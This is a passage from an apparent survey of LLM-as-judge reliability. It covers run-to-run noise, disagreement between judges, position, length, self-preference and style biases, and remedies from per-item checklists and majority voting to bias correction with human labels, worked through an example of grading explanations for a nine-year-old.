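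These changes behave more like noise than bias. In most set-ups, a new layout corrected about as many labels as it made wrong. The overall score may therefore move very little even though the verdicts on individual responses have changed.

### Replacing the judge

The majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 22 of Yagubyan's 29 pairs, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. Each majority came from 50 runs, which removes most of the random variation, so much of the disagreement probably reflects consistent differences between the two models. With only 29 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 58% to 88%. Both models come from OpenAI, and judges from different companies might agree less.

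In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of one judge and between different judges, using the same scale for both. GPT-4o mini scored 200 samples per task ten times, and its scores varied a little even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 then scored the same samples. The scores spread two to four times as widely between judges as between runs of one judge, depending on the quality being scored. Krippendorff's alpha between the three judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68.

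The scores differed partly because some judges were stricter than others. For faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports an answer, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three scores on 90% of the samples. It marked an answer as unfaithful if the source did not state a causal link outright, while Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. Like the teacher and the parent, each judge applied its own standard fairly consistently. But strictness can't explain all of the difference, because the judges also ranked the samples differently, with rank correlations about as low as alpha.

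That comparison did not include tone or suitability for an audience, so the ratio of two to four may not hold for them. But the comparison does show that reruns can give a misleading estimate of uncertainty. An evaluator who ran GPT-4o mini ten times and reported the spread would leave out the larger source of variation.

### A steady judge can still be wrong

Only a comparison with labels shows whether consistent scores are good. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small open models scored 300 responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 answering 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Each judge model scored every response three times with the same rubric.

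| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overscoring, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

When the same judgement was repeated, Llama's scores were more consistent than Qwen's but further from the human scores on every measure. Both models matched the human scores best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. On writing, where the criteria are more subjective, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.13.

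The human raters in this study agreed unusually closely. The correlation between pairs of the nine raters averaged 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of all nine raters. By the standard formula, this implies about 0.965 for a single rater, so agreement is high even without averaging and far above the single-reader figures for the Korean essays.

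Tiwari states that the raters worked independently but does not describe how they were recruited, trained or instructed, or explain why they agreed so closely on a 101-point scale. A wide range of quality may have helped, since GPT-2 sometimes answers correctly and sometimes writes nonsense, and people can easily agree on which is which. That would make the judges' low correlations more striking, because they missed differences that were obvious to the raters. But if the raters shared detailed guidance that the judges were not given, some of the gap would be due to the missing guidance. The gap between repeat agreement and human agreement is too large to dismiss because of some doubt about the labels, though its exact size is uncertain. The results also come from only two small judges scoring a very weak model, so they are a poor guide to current models.

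Stronger judges can also be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and found that two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B, had a reliability above 0.95 between runs but strongly preferred answers in one position. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect reliability if the answers were shown in the same order each time.

Low repeat agreement is more informative than high repeat agreement because it limits how accurate the judge can be. Suppose two runs of a yes-or-no judge agree 80% of the time. On average, the judge then gives its more frequent verdict on a response in at most about 89% of runs, since 0.89² + 0.11² is roughly 0.80. A single run therefore can't match any fixed set of labels more than about 89% of the time. If two runs always agree, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

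Reruns can also show which responses a judge grades inconsistently. If its verdict on a response keeps changing, that response is probably close to the judge's threshold and worth showing to a person. But an evaluator who sends people only these responses will miss the mistakes the judge makes on every run, so people also need to label some responses on which the verdict never changed.

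## Experiments on what sways judges

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's can reveal a consistent error, but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers run controlled experiments in which they change one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and count how many verdicts change.

### How the experiments work

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran such tests on seven LLM judges. Two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, represent the judges of 2024. The other five, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, came out in 2026. The study also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text.

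Each test starts with two answers to a question, one of them known to be better. The researchers ask a judge to choose between them, then add a cue, such as an invented citation in the worse answer, and ask again. The verdict shouldn't change, because the cue doesn't affect which answer is better.

Some verdicts would change even without the cue, so the researchers also send each original prompt twice and subtract the ordinary noise:

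> excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat

If 60 of 500 verdicts (12%) change with the cue and 15 (3%) change on a repeat, the excess is 9 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call this excess a bias only if its entire 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

The effect of a cue also depends on which answer it is added to. A fake citation in the worse answer can mislead a judge that favours citations, while one in the better answer can mislead a judge that penalises them. CALM, the older benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues adapted, added padding only to worse answers, so it could not detect judges that penalise padding too heavily. It also always showed the better answer first, which made any judge that favoured the first position look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order and tested padding and citations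 on both the better and the worse answers.

### Why subjective constraints are harder to test

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change how well either one suits a nine-year-old. But padding answer A with filler may make it harder for a slow reader to follow, so a judge that changes its verdict may be right. Replacing "helpers" with "antibodies" is an even worse experiment, because it changes exactly what the teacher and the parent disagree about.

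Some of Lukassen and colleagues' tests have this problem. For padding and emotional tone, they used pairs of correct, complete answers in which the better one was only clearer and more coherent. When they rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, but not every changed verdict is clearly a mistake. For a maths problem, a reader might reasonably prefer a slightly muddled solution to a clear but angry one.

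Researchers could ask people to grade the altered answers again and keep only the pairs whose labels stayed the same. For the vaccine request, this would require raters who agree on what suits a nine-year-old.

Other experiments keep the text fixed and change what the judge is told about its author. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving the author's age systematically shifted the verdicts, though judges rarely mentioned age in their explanations. Gender labels had almost no effect. Across all the labels tested, the effects were stronger on creative writing than on answers from the forum Explain Like I'm Five, but judges mentioned the label less often, in about 2% of cases compared with 10%. The paper suggests that judges fall back on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. That would make subjective constraints more exposed to bias than objective ones, but the two datasets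 differ in many other ways.

### Order of presentation

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, swapped the order of the two answers in each comparison and found that the judges of the time often changed their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues credit that work with describing judges' biases toward answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers.

Nobody has fully explained the effect of position, but a simple model fits much of the evidence. In this model, being shown first adds, say, half a point to an answer's score. An answer that the judge considers two points better then wins in either position, but if it is only 0.2 points better, whichever answer comes first wins. Lukassen and colleagues' results for decision models fit this account, because most cues mainly changed verdicts that had low confidence, as measured by the models' probabilities.

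Yagubyan's test used pairs of closely matched answers, where order should matter most. The answer labelled first won the majority of runs on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, though the 59% could easily be due to chance. These figures are hard to interpret because the order was reshuffled between runs. If "first" refers to the position, a judge that consistently preferred one text would split its votes between the two positions, yet each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on at least eight questions. If "first" refers to a particular text, the 72% may only reflect a preference for that text.

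The evidence from newer judges is clearer. The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. All eight decision models changed theirs more often, even though some of them are retrained versions of ordinary language models. Norman and colleagues found a strong position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B, but little in three Claude models (0.020 on average) or Kimi K2.5 (0.004), where 0 means no bias.

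Very small models still show position bias. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked judges which of two responses had more of a given quality, such as clarity. The two smallest judges, versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, picked the second response about 80% of the time, even after the responses were swapped. Judges that also handle images vary widely, according to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026).

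Position bias matters less when checking constraints than when ranking models, because a judge answering a yes-or-no question about one response has no second response to favour.

### Length

A judge may favour long answers because length is usually a fair sign of effort and completeness, though not when the extra words add nothing.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effects of filler and real content separately by padding some answers and cutting content from others. On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the longer answer, with scores of +0.44 and +0.40, where 0 means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. GPT-4o and Claude still preferred the fuller answer when the shorter one had lost real content, so they were responding to the content of the extra words.

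Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench. The largest bias was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005. The researchers warn against generalising, since they used one prompt and one way of measuring length differences. Their result is compatible with the large preferences in *Judging the Judges*, because a judge can be unaffected by ordinary differences in length and still favour deliberately padded answers.

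The newest judges may penalize length instead of rewarding it. Lukassen and colleagues found that padding the better answer still changed verdicts in all five of the 2026 judges. A preference for length would only have helped the better answer, so these judges probably marked it down for the padding. The penalty may be partly justified, since the answer's only advantage was its clarity, which padding can reduce, but the prompt had instructed the judges to ignore length.

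Length bias has shrunk in some judges, but less consistently than position bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that switching on reasoning raised the share of cases in which judges withstood other biases from 83–91% to 91–94%. The paper leaves length out of that average because it was harder to resist. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges of images and text were more vulnerable to wordiness than to position. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges showed length bias, the exception being Skywork.

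Both answers to the vaccine request must stay under 120 words, which limits how much length alone can sway a judge. But a judge could still favour answer B because it includes more detail without being much longer. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) treats a preference for needlessly rich content as a separate bias from a preference for length.

### The judge's own or familiar text

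Two explanations for self-preference are common. One is that a judge may recognise its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites research that links the strength of the preference to this ability. The other is that a judge may favour familiar text, meaning text it finds easy to predict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) notes this explanation from later research. Such a judge would favour responses from similar models as well as its own.

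A judge may prefer its own responses because they are better, so Pombal and colleagues measured bias by counting only false passes, where the judge passes a response that should fail. They divided the judge's false-pass rate on its own responses by its average false-pass rate on responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 1.5 means that the judge passes its own failures 50% more often than those of unrelated models.

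They tested 12 judges on three benchmarks: IFEval; LiveCodeBench, which checks code with hidden tests; and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with many subjective items. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
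| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was not significant, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. So self-preference can occur even with objective constraints, but the evidence is weak for most of these judges.

A bias toward its own code is only one possible explanation for GPT-5's high ratio of 20 on code. GPT-5 graded 97% of all the code items correctly, so it probably passed few failures by other models, and a small denominator can easily make a ratio large. GPT-5 may also have repeated its own mistakes, since a model that misreads a problem when it writes the code is likely to misread it again when it grades the code.

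HealthBench is closest to the problem of grading tone and audience, but it had no true verdicts to compare against, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick were on that panel, so the reference partly reflected their own verdicts, which lowers their ratios. GPT-5 was not on the panel, although another OpenAI model was. GPT-5's higher ratio is therefore not strictly comparable with theirs.

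Self-preference shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than the panel did. The bias was stronger on items about communication than on items about accuracy, which suggests that vague standards make it easier for a judge to favour itself. On IFEval, the bias was much stronger when judges compared two responses than when they graded rubric items.

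Other studies found less self-preference. DeShong and colleagues had five judges score two small models that coached dental hygiene students, and no judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own family. But both models were trained on examples written by Claude, so their responses may have sounded more alike than those of their parent models. *Judging the Judges* found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favour their own family. These studies use different measures from the 2023 work, so they can't show whether self-preference has shrunk.

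### Polished style over compliance

LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark, tested whether judges favor superficial appeal over following the instruction, which is the bias most relevant to constraints. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the harder pairs, the one that doesn't has some superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone, and weaker judges of the time often chose it.

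*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separately tests features that make an answer appealing, including attractive formatting and confident wording. It controls for length in each test because formatted answers are often longer, and a judge might be reacting to the length.

Cao and colleagues report results for newer judges on pairs of this kind from a benchmark called RM-Bench. In each pair, the better response is plain and the worse one is more elaborate and heavily formatted. On average, the 21 judges agreed with the benchmark on only 65% of the pairs, but agreement varied widely from judge to judge.

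| Judge | Chose the plain, better response |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.7% |

Mistral Small did worse than random guessing. Gemma improved by about 35 points between versions 3 and 4, which suggests that this bias has shrunk too. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large model from 2026, still chose the worse response more than a third of the time. Cao and colleagues tested only this pairing of styles. Without results for pairs in which both responses are plain, it is unclear how many mistakes came from the formatting and how many from the difficulty of the questions.

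These judges were choosing the better response overall. A judge that checks a single rubric item has a narrower task, so polish may sway it less.

### Which qualities judges reward

Controlled experiments test only the features that a researcher thinks of changing. Cao and colleagues instead started from the judges' verdicts and worked out which qualities predicted them. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, and each of the 21 judges chose the better response in every pair. The judges also compared the two responses separately on each of 87 attributes, such as warmth, depth and readability. They made each comparison with the responses in both orders, and it counted only if the judge picked the same response both times.

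For each judge, Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which assigns every attribute a weight to predict the judge's choices as well as possible. An attribute gets a large weight if it helps predict those choices after the other 86 are taken into account. For the 19 judges without a severe position bias, the predictions were right about 82% of the time.

Another table in the paper has columns for coverage, accuracy and strength, which are easy to misread as describing the judges' own choices.

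- **Coverage** is the share of pairs for which a judge gave the same answer in both orders about which response had more of the attribute.
- **Accuracy** is how often the response with more of the attribute was also the one that the dataset labelled as better. It takes the judge's word for which response had more, and reports the middle value across the judges.
- **Strength** is the distance between accuracy and 50%. An accuracy of 64.7% gives a strength of 0.147.

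People labeled about two-thirds of the pairs. The other labels come from language models or benchmark answer keys, depending on the dataset. The last column below instead shows the size of the attribute's weight in predicting the judges' own choices, where 1 is the average for all 87 attributes.

| Attribute | Coverage | Accuracy | Strength | Size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience adaptation | 30.1% | 72.4% | 0.224 | 0.73 |
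| Depth | 59.2% | 64.7% | 0.147 | 0.27 |
| Elaboration | 64.9% | 64.7% | 0.147 | 0.49 |
| Technicality | 43.8% | 63.7% | 0.137 | 0.51 |
| Linguistic complexity | 55.9% | 63.1% | 0.131 | 0.46 |
| Readability | 53.1% | 62.0% | 0.120 | 0.83 |

Responses with more depth, elaboration, technicality and linguistic complexity won more often than not, and so did more readable ones. These results are compatible because an answer can be both technical and easy to read, and because each row covers a different selection of pairs.

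Depth has the smallest regression weight of all 87 attributes, so knowing which response is deeper adds almost nothing once the other attributes are known. But depth overlaps with detail, breadth and informativeness, and a regression divides the weight among attributes that tend to occur together. A judge could therefore strongly prefer detailed answers even if each of these attributes has a small weight. The column also doesn't show whether each judge rewarded or penalised the attribute. *JudgeProfile* shows that labelled winners tend to be more detailed, but it doesn't prove that judges overvalue detail.

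### What this could mean for the vaccine answers

Answer B has more depth, more technical vocabulary and more complex sentences than answer A. These would usually be good signs in an explanation. A judge that treated them as good signs in the vaccine request too could favour answer B, even if answer A suited the child better.

This is an inference, as no well-known experiment has varied the amount of detail in a response while keeping its suitability for a particular reader fixed, and one would be difficult to design. The coverage column still gives some reason for concern, because judges could consistently say which response was more elaborate in about 65% of pairs, but which was better adapted to its audience in only 30%. Most of the requests probably didn't name an audience, which would explain much of the difference. But if a judge finds detail easier to recognise than suitability, it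 may judge suitability by the amount of detail.

One of Cao and colleagues' published examples resembles an audience constraint. The user asks for a definition of inflation "in simple terms". Response A compares inflation to blowing up a balloon, and response B gives a textbook definition that mentions the supply of money. Of the 21 judges, 19 consistently found A more accessible and 20 found B more informative. Thirteen preferred A overall and eight preferred B, so most of them gave more weight to the user's request for simplicity than to the extra information.

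The dataset's label favoured B, as did four of the seven human raters. The majority of judges weren't necessarily wrong, though. The balloon comparison is easy to follow but explains very little, much like the parent's complaint about answer A. This is also only one example, and Cao and colleagues chose it because judges disagreed about it.

### Human raters have biases too

People respond to some of the same cues as LLM judges. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues used language models to write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertive wording could make people think a response contained fewer factual errors than it did. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges, and work from 2023 in which both favoured longer answers, LLM judges more strongly.

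*JudgeProfile* offers some newer evidence, mostly from human labels. The response that the judges considered more fluent was the labelled winner 72.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the more confident response and 58.7% for the wordier one. These correlations don't show that fluency or confidence caused anybody to choose a response. A writer who knows the answer often sounds confident, and a fluent response is usually easier to use.

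Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 23 of the pairs, most of which the LLM judges had disagreed on. The human majority matched the LLM majority on 54 of 55 comparisons of the responses' individual attributes, but on only 13 of the 22 pairs for which people had an overall favourite.

Neither group consistently preferred the longer or more informative response. When a user mentioned a plan to watch *Batman Begins*, the judges favoured a paragraph of facts about the film by 12 to 9, while people preferred a short, friendly reply by 5 to 1. When a user made a pun about stolen lamps, the judges favoured a one-line joke by 13 to 8, while people preferred a long, sympathetic reply by 4 to 2. These results show that two groups can describe the responses in the same way and still disagree about which is better, but the pairs were handpicked and the human group was tiny, so they don't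 show how often people and judges differ.

People and LLM judges have probably been biased in the same direction by length, formatting and confident wording, at least in the case of older LLM judges. If newer LLM judges penalize padding more than people do, the two groups could have opposite biases.

### What shared biases do to measured agreement

Suppose a panel of adults and an LLM judge each grade 100 explanations for nine-year-olds. A comprehension test with real children, using a pass mark that everyone accepts, shows that 60 are suitable and 40 are not. Of the unsuitable ones, 20 are too detailed and 20 are too vague.

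If the panel and the judge both favor detail, they pass the 60 suitable explanations and the 20 that are too detailed. They agree on all 100, so the judge looks perfect even though both are wrong about 20. The judge's rate of false passes is 0 when measured against the panel, but 50% (20 of the 40 unsuitable explanations) when measured against the children.

Now suppose the judge is too lenient with detailed explanations and the panel is too lenient with vague ones. Each is still right about 80 explanations, but they disagree about all 40 unsuitable ones. Their agreement falls to 60%, which makes the judge look far worse even though it is as accurate as before.

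Improving a judge can therefore lower its agreement with the panel. If a developer removed the bias toward detail from the judge in the first example, the judge would grade all 100 explanations correctly, but its agreement with the panel would drop from 100% to 80%. A developer who chose judges by agreement alone would keep the biased version.

DeShong and colleagues point out that agreement between LLM judges can mislead in the same way. For human preferences, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* recommends measuring specific biases as well as agreement, because a single agreement figure can hide each judge's peculiarities.

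### When a bias is a legitimate preference

Some of these "biases" are arguably just good taste. Most people who ask how something works want a reasonably complete answer, so a judge that rewards detail will often be right. Cao and colleagues largely take this view, treating many disagreements between judges as differences in priorities with no single correct answer. For example, Gemma 4 31B weights following instructions above correctness, while its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, weights empathy above correctness.

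The labels support the objection. In Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, the longer response won 79% of the time. In another dataset, which includes comparisons based on correctness, it won 27% of the time. A judge with a mild preference for longer answers would look sensible on Nectar and biased on the other dataset.

But the objection applies to some cues more than others. Nobody who asks for an explanation wants it to score higher because it was shown first or because the judge wrote it. Better responses from the judge also can't explain Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which counts only items that those responses failed.

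Whether a judge's preference for length, detail or style is a bias depends on what the user asked for. A judge that rewards detail is applying the user's standard if the answer is for a medical student, but may be substituting its own if the answer is for a nine-year-old. Even then, the child's parent might want a challenging explanation, so a researcher has to decide what the user meant before calling the preference a bias.

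## Tests of ways to reduce noise and bias

A judge can still give poor verdicts after the evaluator has decided what the user meant. Some remedies change the judge's task or collect more verdicts, while others use human labels to measure the error that remains. One of the simplest is to give the judge only part of a checklist at a time.

### One item per call

Pan and colleagues had two models grade a sample of RubricEval's items in four ways. Each model received either a single item or the full checklist, and either answered directly or gave its reasoning first. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

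| Judge's task | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One item, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One item, reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Both changes helped both judges, but the test favours the changes because RubricEval leaves out every item on which its four labelling judges agreed when they graded whole checklists. GPT-4.1 was one of those four judges, and the easy labels are verdicts it had already given when it graded items separately with reasons, so it was almost bound to match them again. It scored 95.7% on the easy items and 63.2% on the hard ones. Qwen2.5 had no part in the labelling and still gained 16 points, so the improvement is probably real, though probably smaller on ordinary items.

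Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect with human labels. Three language researchers graded 100 cases with soft constraints, and the team measured each judge's precision, which normally means the share of its passes that were correct. Qwen3 32B's precision rose from 74.5% when it graded all constraints at once to 83.5% when it graded them one at a time. The precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger judge, rose only from 86.3% to 88.7%, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

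Grading checklist items separately also brings different judges' scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same responses on CFBench, a Chinese benchmark of constraints. When the judges graded whole checklists without reasoning, the model that wrote the responses scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded items separately with reasoning, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%. The trial had no human labels, so it can't show whether the scores became more accurate. The remaining 12-point gap is larger than many differences between competing models.

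Checklists and written reasoning require more computation. A five-item checklist takes five calls instead of one, each call repeats the instruction and the response, and the reasoning adds text to every call. An evaluator can save some of this computation by using a program to check word limits.

### Votes and panels

An evaluator can also run one judge several times and take the majority verdict. Wen and colleagues tried this with two judges on IF-RewardBench and measured how well each ranked the responses.

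| Votes per constraint | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.298 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.294 |

GLM-4.6 stopped improving after five votes and Qwen3 after three. Even with seven votes, GLM-4.6's correlation stayed well below the 0.609 that Gemini 3 Pro reached with one. Reasoning mattered more than voting for GLM-4.6, whose correlation fell to 0.284 when the researchers switched reasoning off.

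Voting over repeated runs moves each verdict towards the one the judge gives most often, whether or not it is correct. If a judge gives the right verdict on a response in 70% of runs, the majority of five runs is right about 84% of the time. But if a preference for detail makes the judge right in only 30% of runs, the majority of five is right about 16% of the time. The gains from voting run out because further votes change almost nothing once the majority is stable.

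A panel of different models can reduce bias further, because one judge's bias may offset another's. To choose a labelling method for RubricEval, Pan and colleagues tested panels on 506 judgements that two people had labelled. When all four judges on a panel agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time. In the best method, two reasoning models read the four judges' explanations and then gave their own verdicts, which were accepted only if they matched. This raised accuracy on the disputed items to 85.4%, probably partly because the two models could leave the hardest items undecided.

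The 96.6% covers all kinds of constraint, including formats and word counts, and unanimous judges may be less trustworthy on subjective ones. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three LLM judges and a group of people graded explanations of why a program had failed. All three judges were more lenient than the people, so a vote among them would also be lenient. They were especially lenient on brevity, where they passed about 90% of the explanations.

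Choosing judges from different companies doesn't necessarily make their grades match people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges from five developers with three human raters on questions about culture. On answer quality, judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. The items, judges and raters were the same for all three rubrics, so the judges' general ability can't explain the drop.

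### Rewriting the audience constraint

Judges and people may also disagree because "for a nine-year-old" leaves so much open. An evaluator could replace it with narrower items:

- Does the answer explain every scientific term where it first appears?
- Does it use a comparison or example that a nine-year-old would know?
- Does it leave out details that are likely to frighten a child?

Answer A passes the first item, since it says what germs are and what a vaccine does. Answer B explains "antibodies" but not "cells" or "proteins", so it fails if the rater applies the item strictly. The parent and the teacher have fewer reasons to disagree about this item than about the original request. They could still disagree about the other two, because a "team" that "hunts down germs" may not count as a familiar comparison, and "you can get very ill" will worry only some children.

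Some evidence suggests that narrower items raise agreement. In Qin and colleagues' test, experts agreed more on yes-or-no items than on overall ratings. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade medical students' practice interviews with simulated patients. On the exam's checklist, its intraclass correlation with human evaluators was 0.41 over all 67 interviews, and 0.85 at the stations where the student only had to deal with a patient. When human raters scored 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, their intraclass correlations with each other were 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04, so there is almost no human standard to compare a judge with. But a checklist of what a student asked doesn't measure naturalness, so this comparison doesn't show that an evaluator could split naturalness into items and still measure it.

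*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), the most direct test of rewriting criteria, found that it increased LLM judges' agreement with each other but not with people. A language model split rubrics from three datasets into 75 narrower criteria and found none that a program could check. It then rewrote the criteria on which a panel of LLM judges had disagreed, using the disputed examples and the judges' explanations. The rewriting used no human labels, so the new wording could settle a dispute among judges in a way that people would reject.

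The same can happen when a person writes the items. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations define every scientific term, and a class of nine-year-olds can follow 50 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20. Two raters could agree perfectly on the item about terms, but it would correctly predict whether the class can follow an explanation in only 55 of the 100 cases. A page from an immunology textbook could pass by defining all its terms. The evaluator should therefore compare the items' results with people's verdicts on the original constraint, or with a comprehension test, before using the items as a replacement.

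### Detailed rubrics and examples

An evaluator can keep a constraint whole and describe what each score means. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024) on eight datasets with human ratings of 34 qualities. One prompt gave the judge only the name of the quality, and another added a definition and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The fuller prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings from 0.468 to 0.469. The correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, but fell for Phi-3 Medium.

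Averaged over the judges, the descriptions helped more on the two collections of short stories, raising the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 on one and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other. Raters of these stories judged qualities such as surprise and empathy, which mean different things to different people, so describing them may help a judge more than defining fluency does. All the judges tested are now old, and newer ones may follow a detailed rubric more closely.

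Examples don't reliably help either. Belem and colleagues' judge of school level did no better overall with five examples than with none. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for assessing benchmarks, recommends giving human raters a concrete example for each score. This seems sensible for a phrase like "for a nine-year-old", because an example of a borderline pass shows the pass mark more clearly than an adjective does. However, the examples would also build the evaluator's own view of children into every verdict.

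The number of possible scores also affects measured agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three automated judges with people on long research reports. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when the judges could also give partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but part of the difference comes from having a third label, since random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. So the result doesn't rule out Wen and colleagues' suggestion that subjective constraints need a finer scale.

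### Simulated readers

A language model could also play the child, read the explanation and answer questions about it. If the model made the mistakes a child makes, its answers would test comprehension more directly than an adult's opinion of what a child can follow.

So far, models do too well on the test to stand in for a child. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian fifth grader, aged 10 or 11, and warned them that such a pupil may get some wrong. Real pupils averaged 68.7%, but the simulated pupils scored nearly perfectly. More capable models were worse at the simulation, and random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than any leading model did. A child simulated this way would easily follow answer B, and probably the immunology textbook, even if a real child could not.

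*KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulates readers of science news more carefully. The simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read the article, form a short memory of it, and answer again without rereading it. The researchers adjusted the simulation until its answers were distributed like those of real participants, and they say it isn't meant to replace human evaluation. To simulate nine-year-olds this way, an evaluator would first need test results from real ones, and would still have to check that the simulation worked on new topics.

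### Correcting a score with human labels

To measure the error that remains after these remedies, an evaluator can have people label a random sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives estimates of s, the share of compliant responses that the judge passes, and f, the share of violating responses that it passes.

In an invented example, a judge passes 1,300 of a model's 2,000 explanations for nine-year-olds, a raw score of 65%. People then label another 200 of the model's explanations, chosen at random, and find 120 suitable and 80 unsuitable. The judge passed 114 of the suitable ones, so s is 0.95, and 16 of the unsuitable ones, so f is 0.20. The correction described earlier gives (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75, or 60%.

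The raw score looks precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 67%, but the corrected score falls outside this interval. The interval accounts only for the choice of explanations, not for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues give an interval that also includes the uncertainty about s and f, with small adjustments for small samples, and here it runs from 53% to 66%. The 200 human labels alone would give a score of 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts added very little.

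Another method gives a more precise estimate from the same labels. In the labelled sample, the judge passed 130 explanations and people passed 120, so the judge's score was 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from the raw 65% also gives 60%, but with a narrower interval of 55% to 65%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that includes PPI++, which Fiedler tested.

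The subtraction can fail when the evaluator reuses the labels for a different model. If a second model truly complies 90% of the time and the judge's s and f stay the same, the judge passes 87.5% of its explanations. This is below 90% because the judge now fails more good explanations than it passes bad ones. Subtracting 5 points gives 82.5%, which is even less accurate than the raw score. Lee and colleagues' correction gives (0.875 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75, or 90%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better when the evaluator has fresh labels for each model. If the evaluator reuses an old set, the correction by s and f is safer, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

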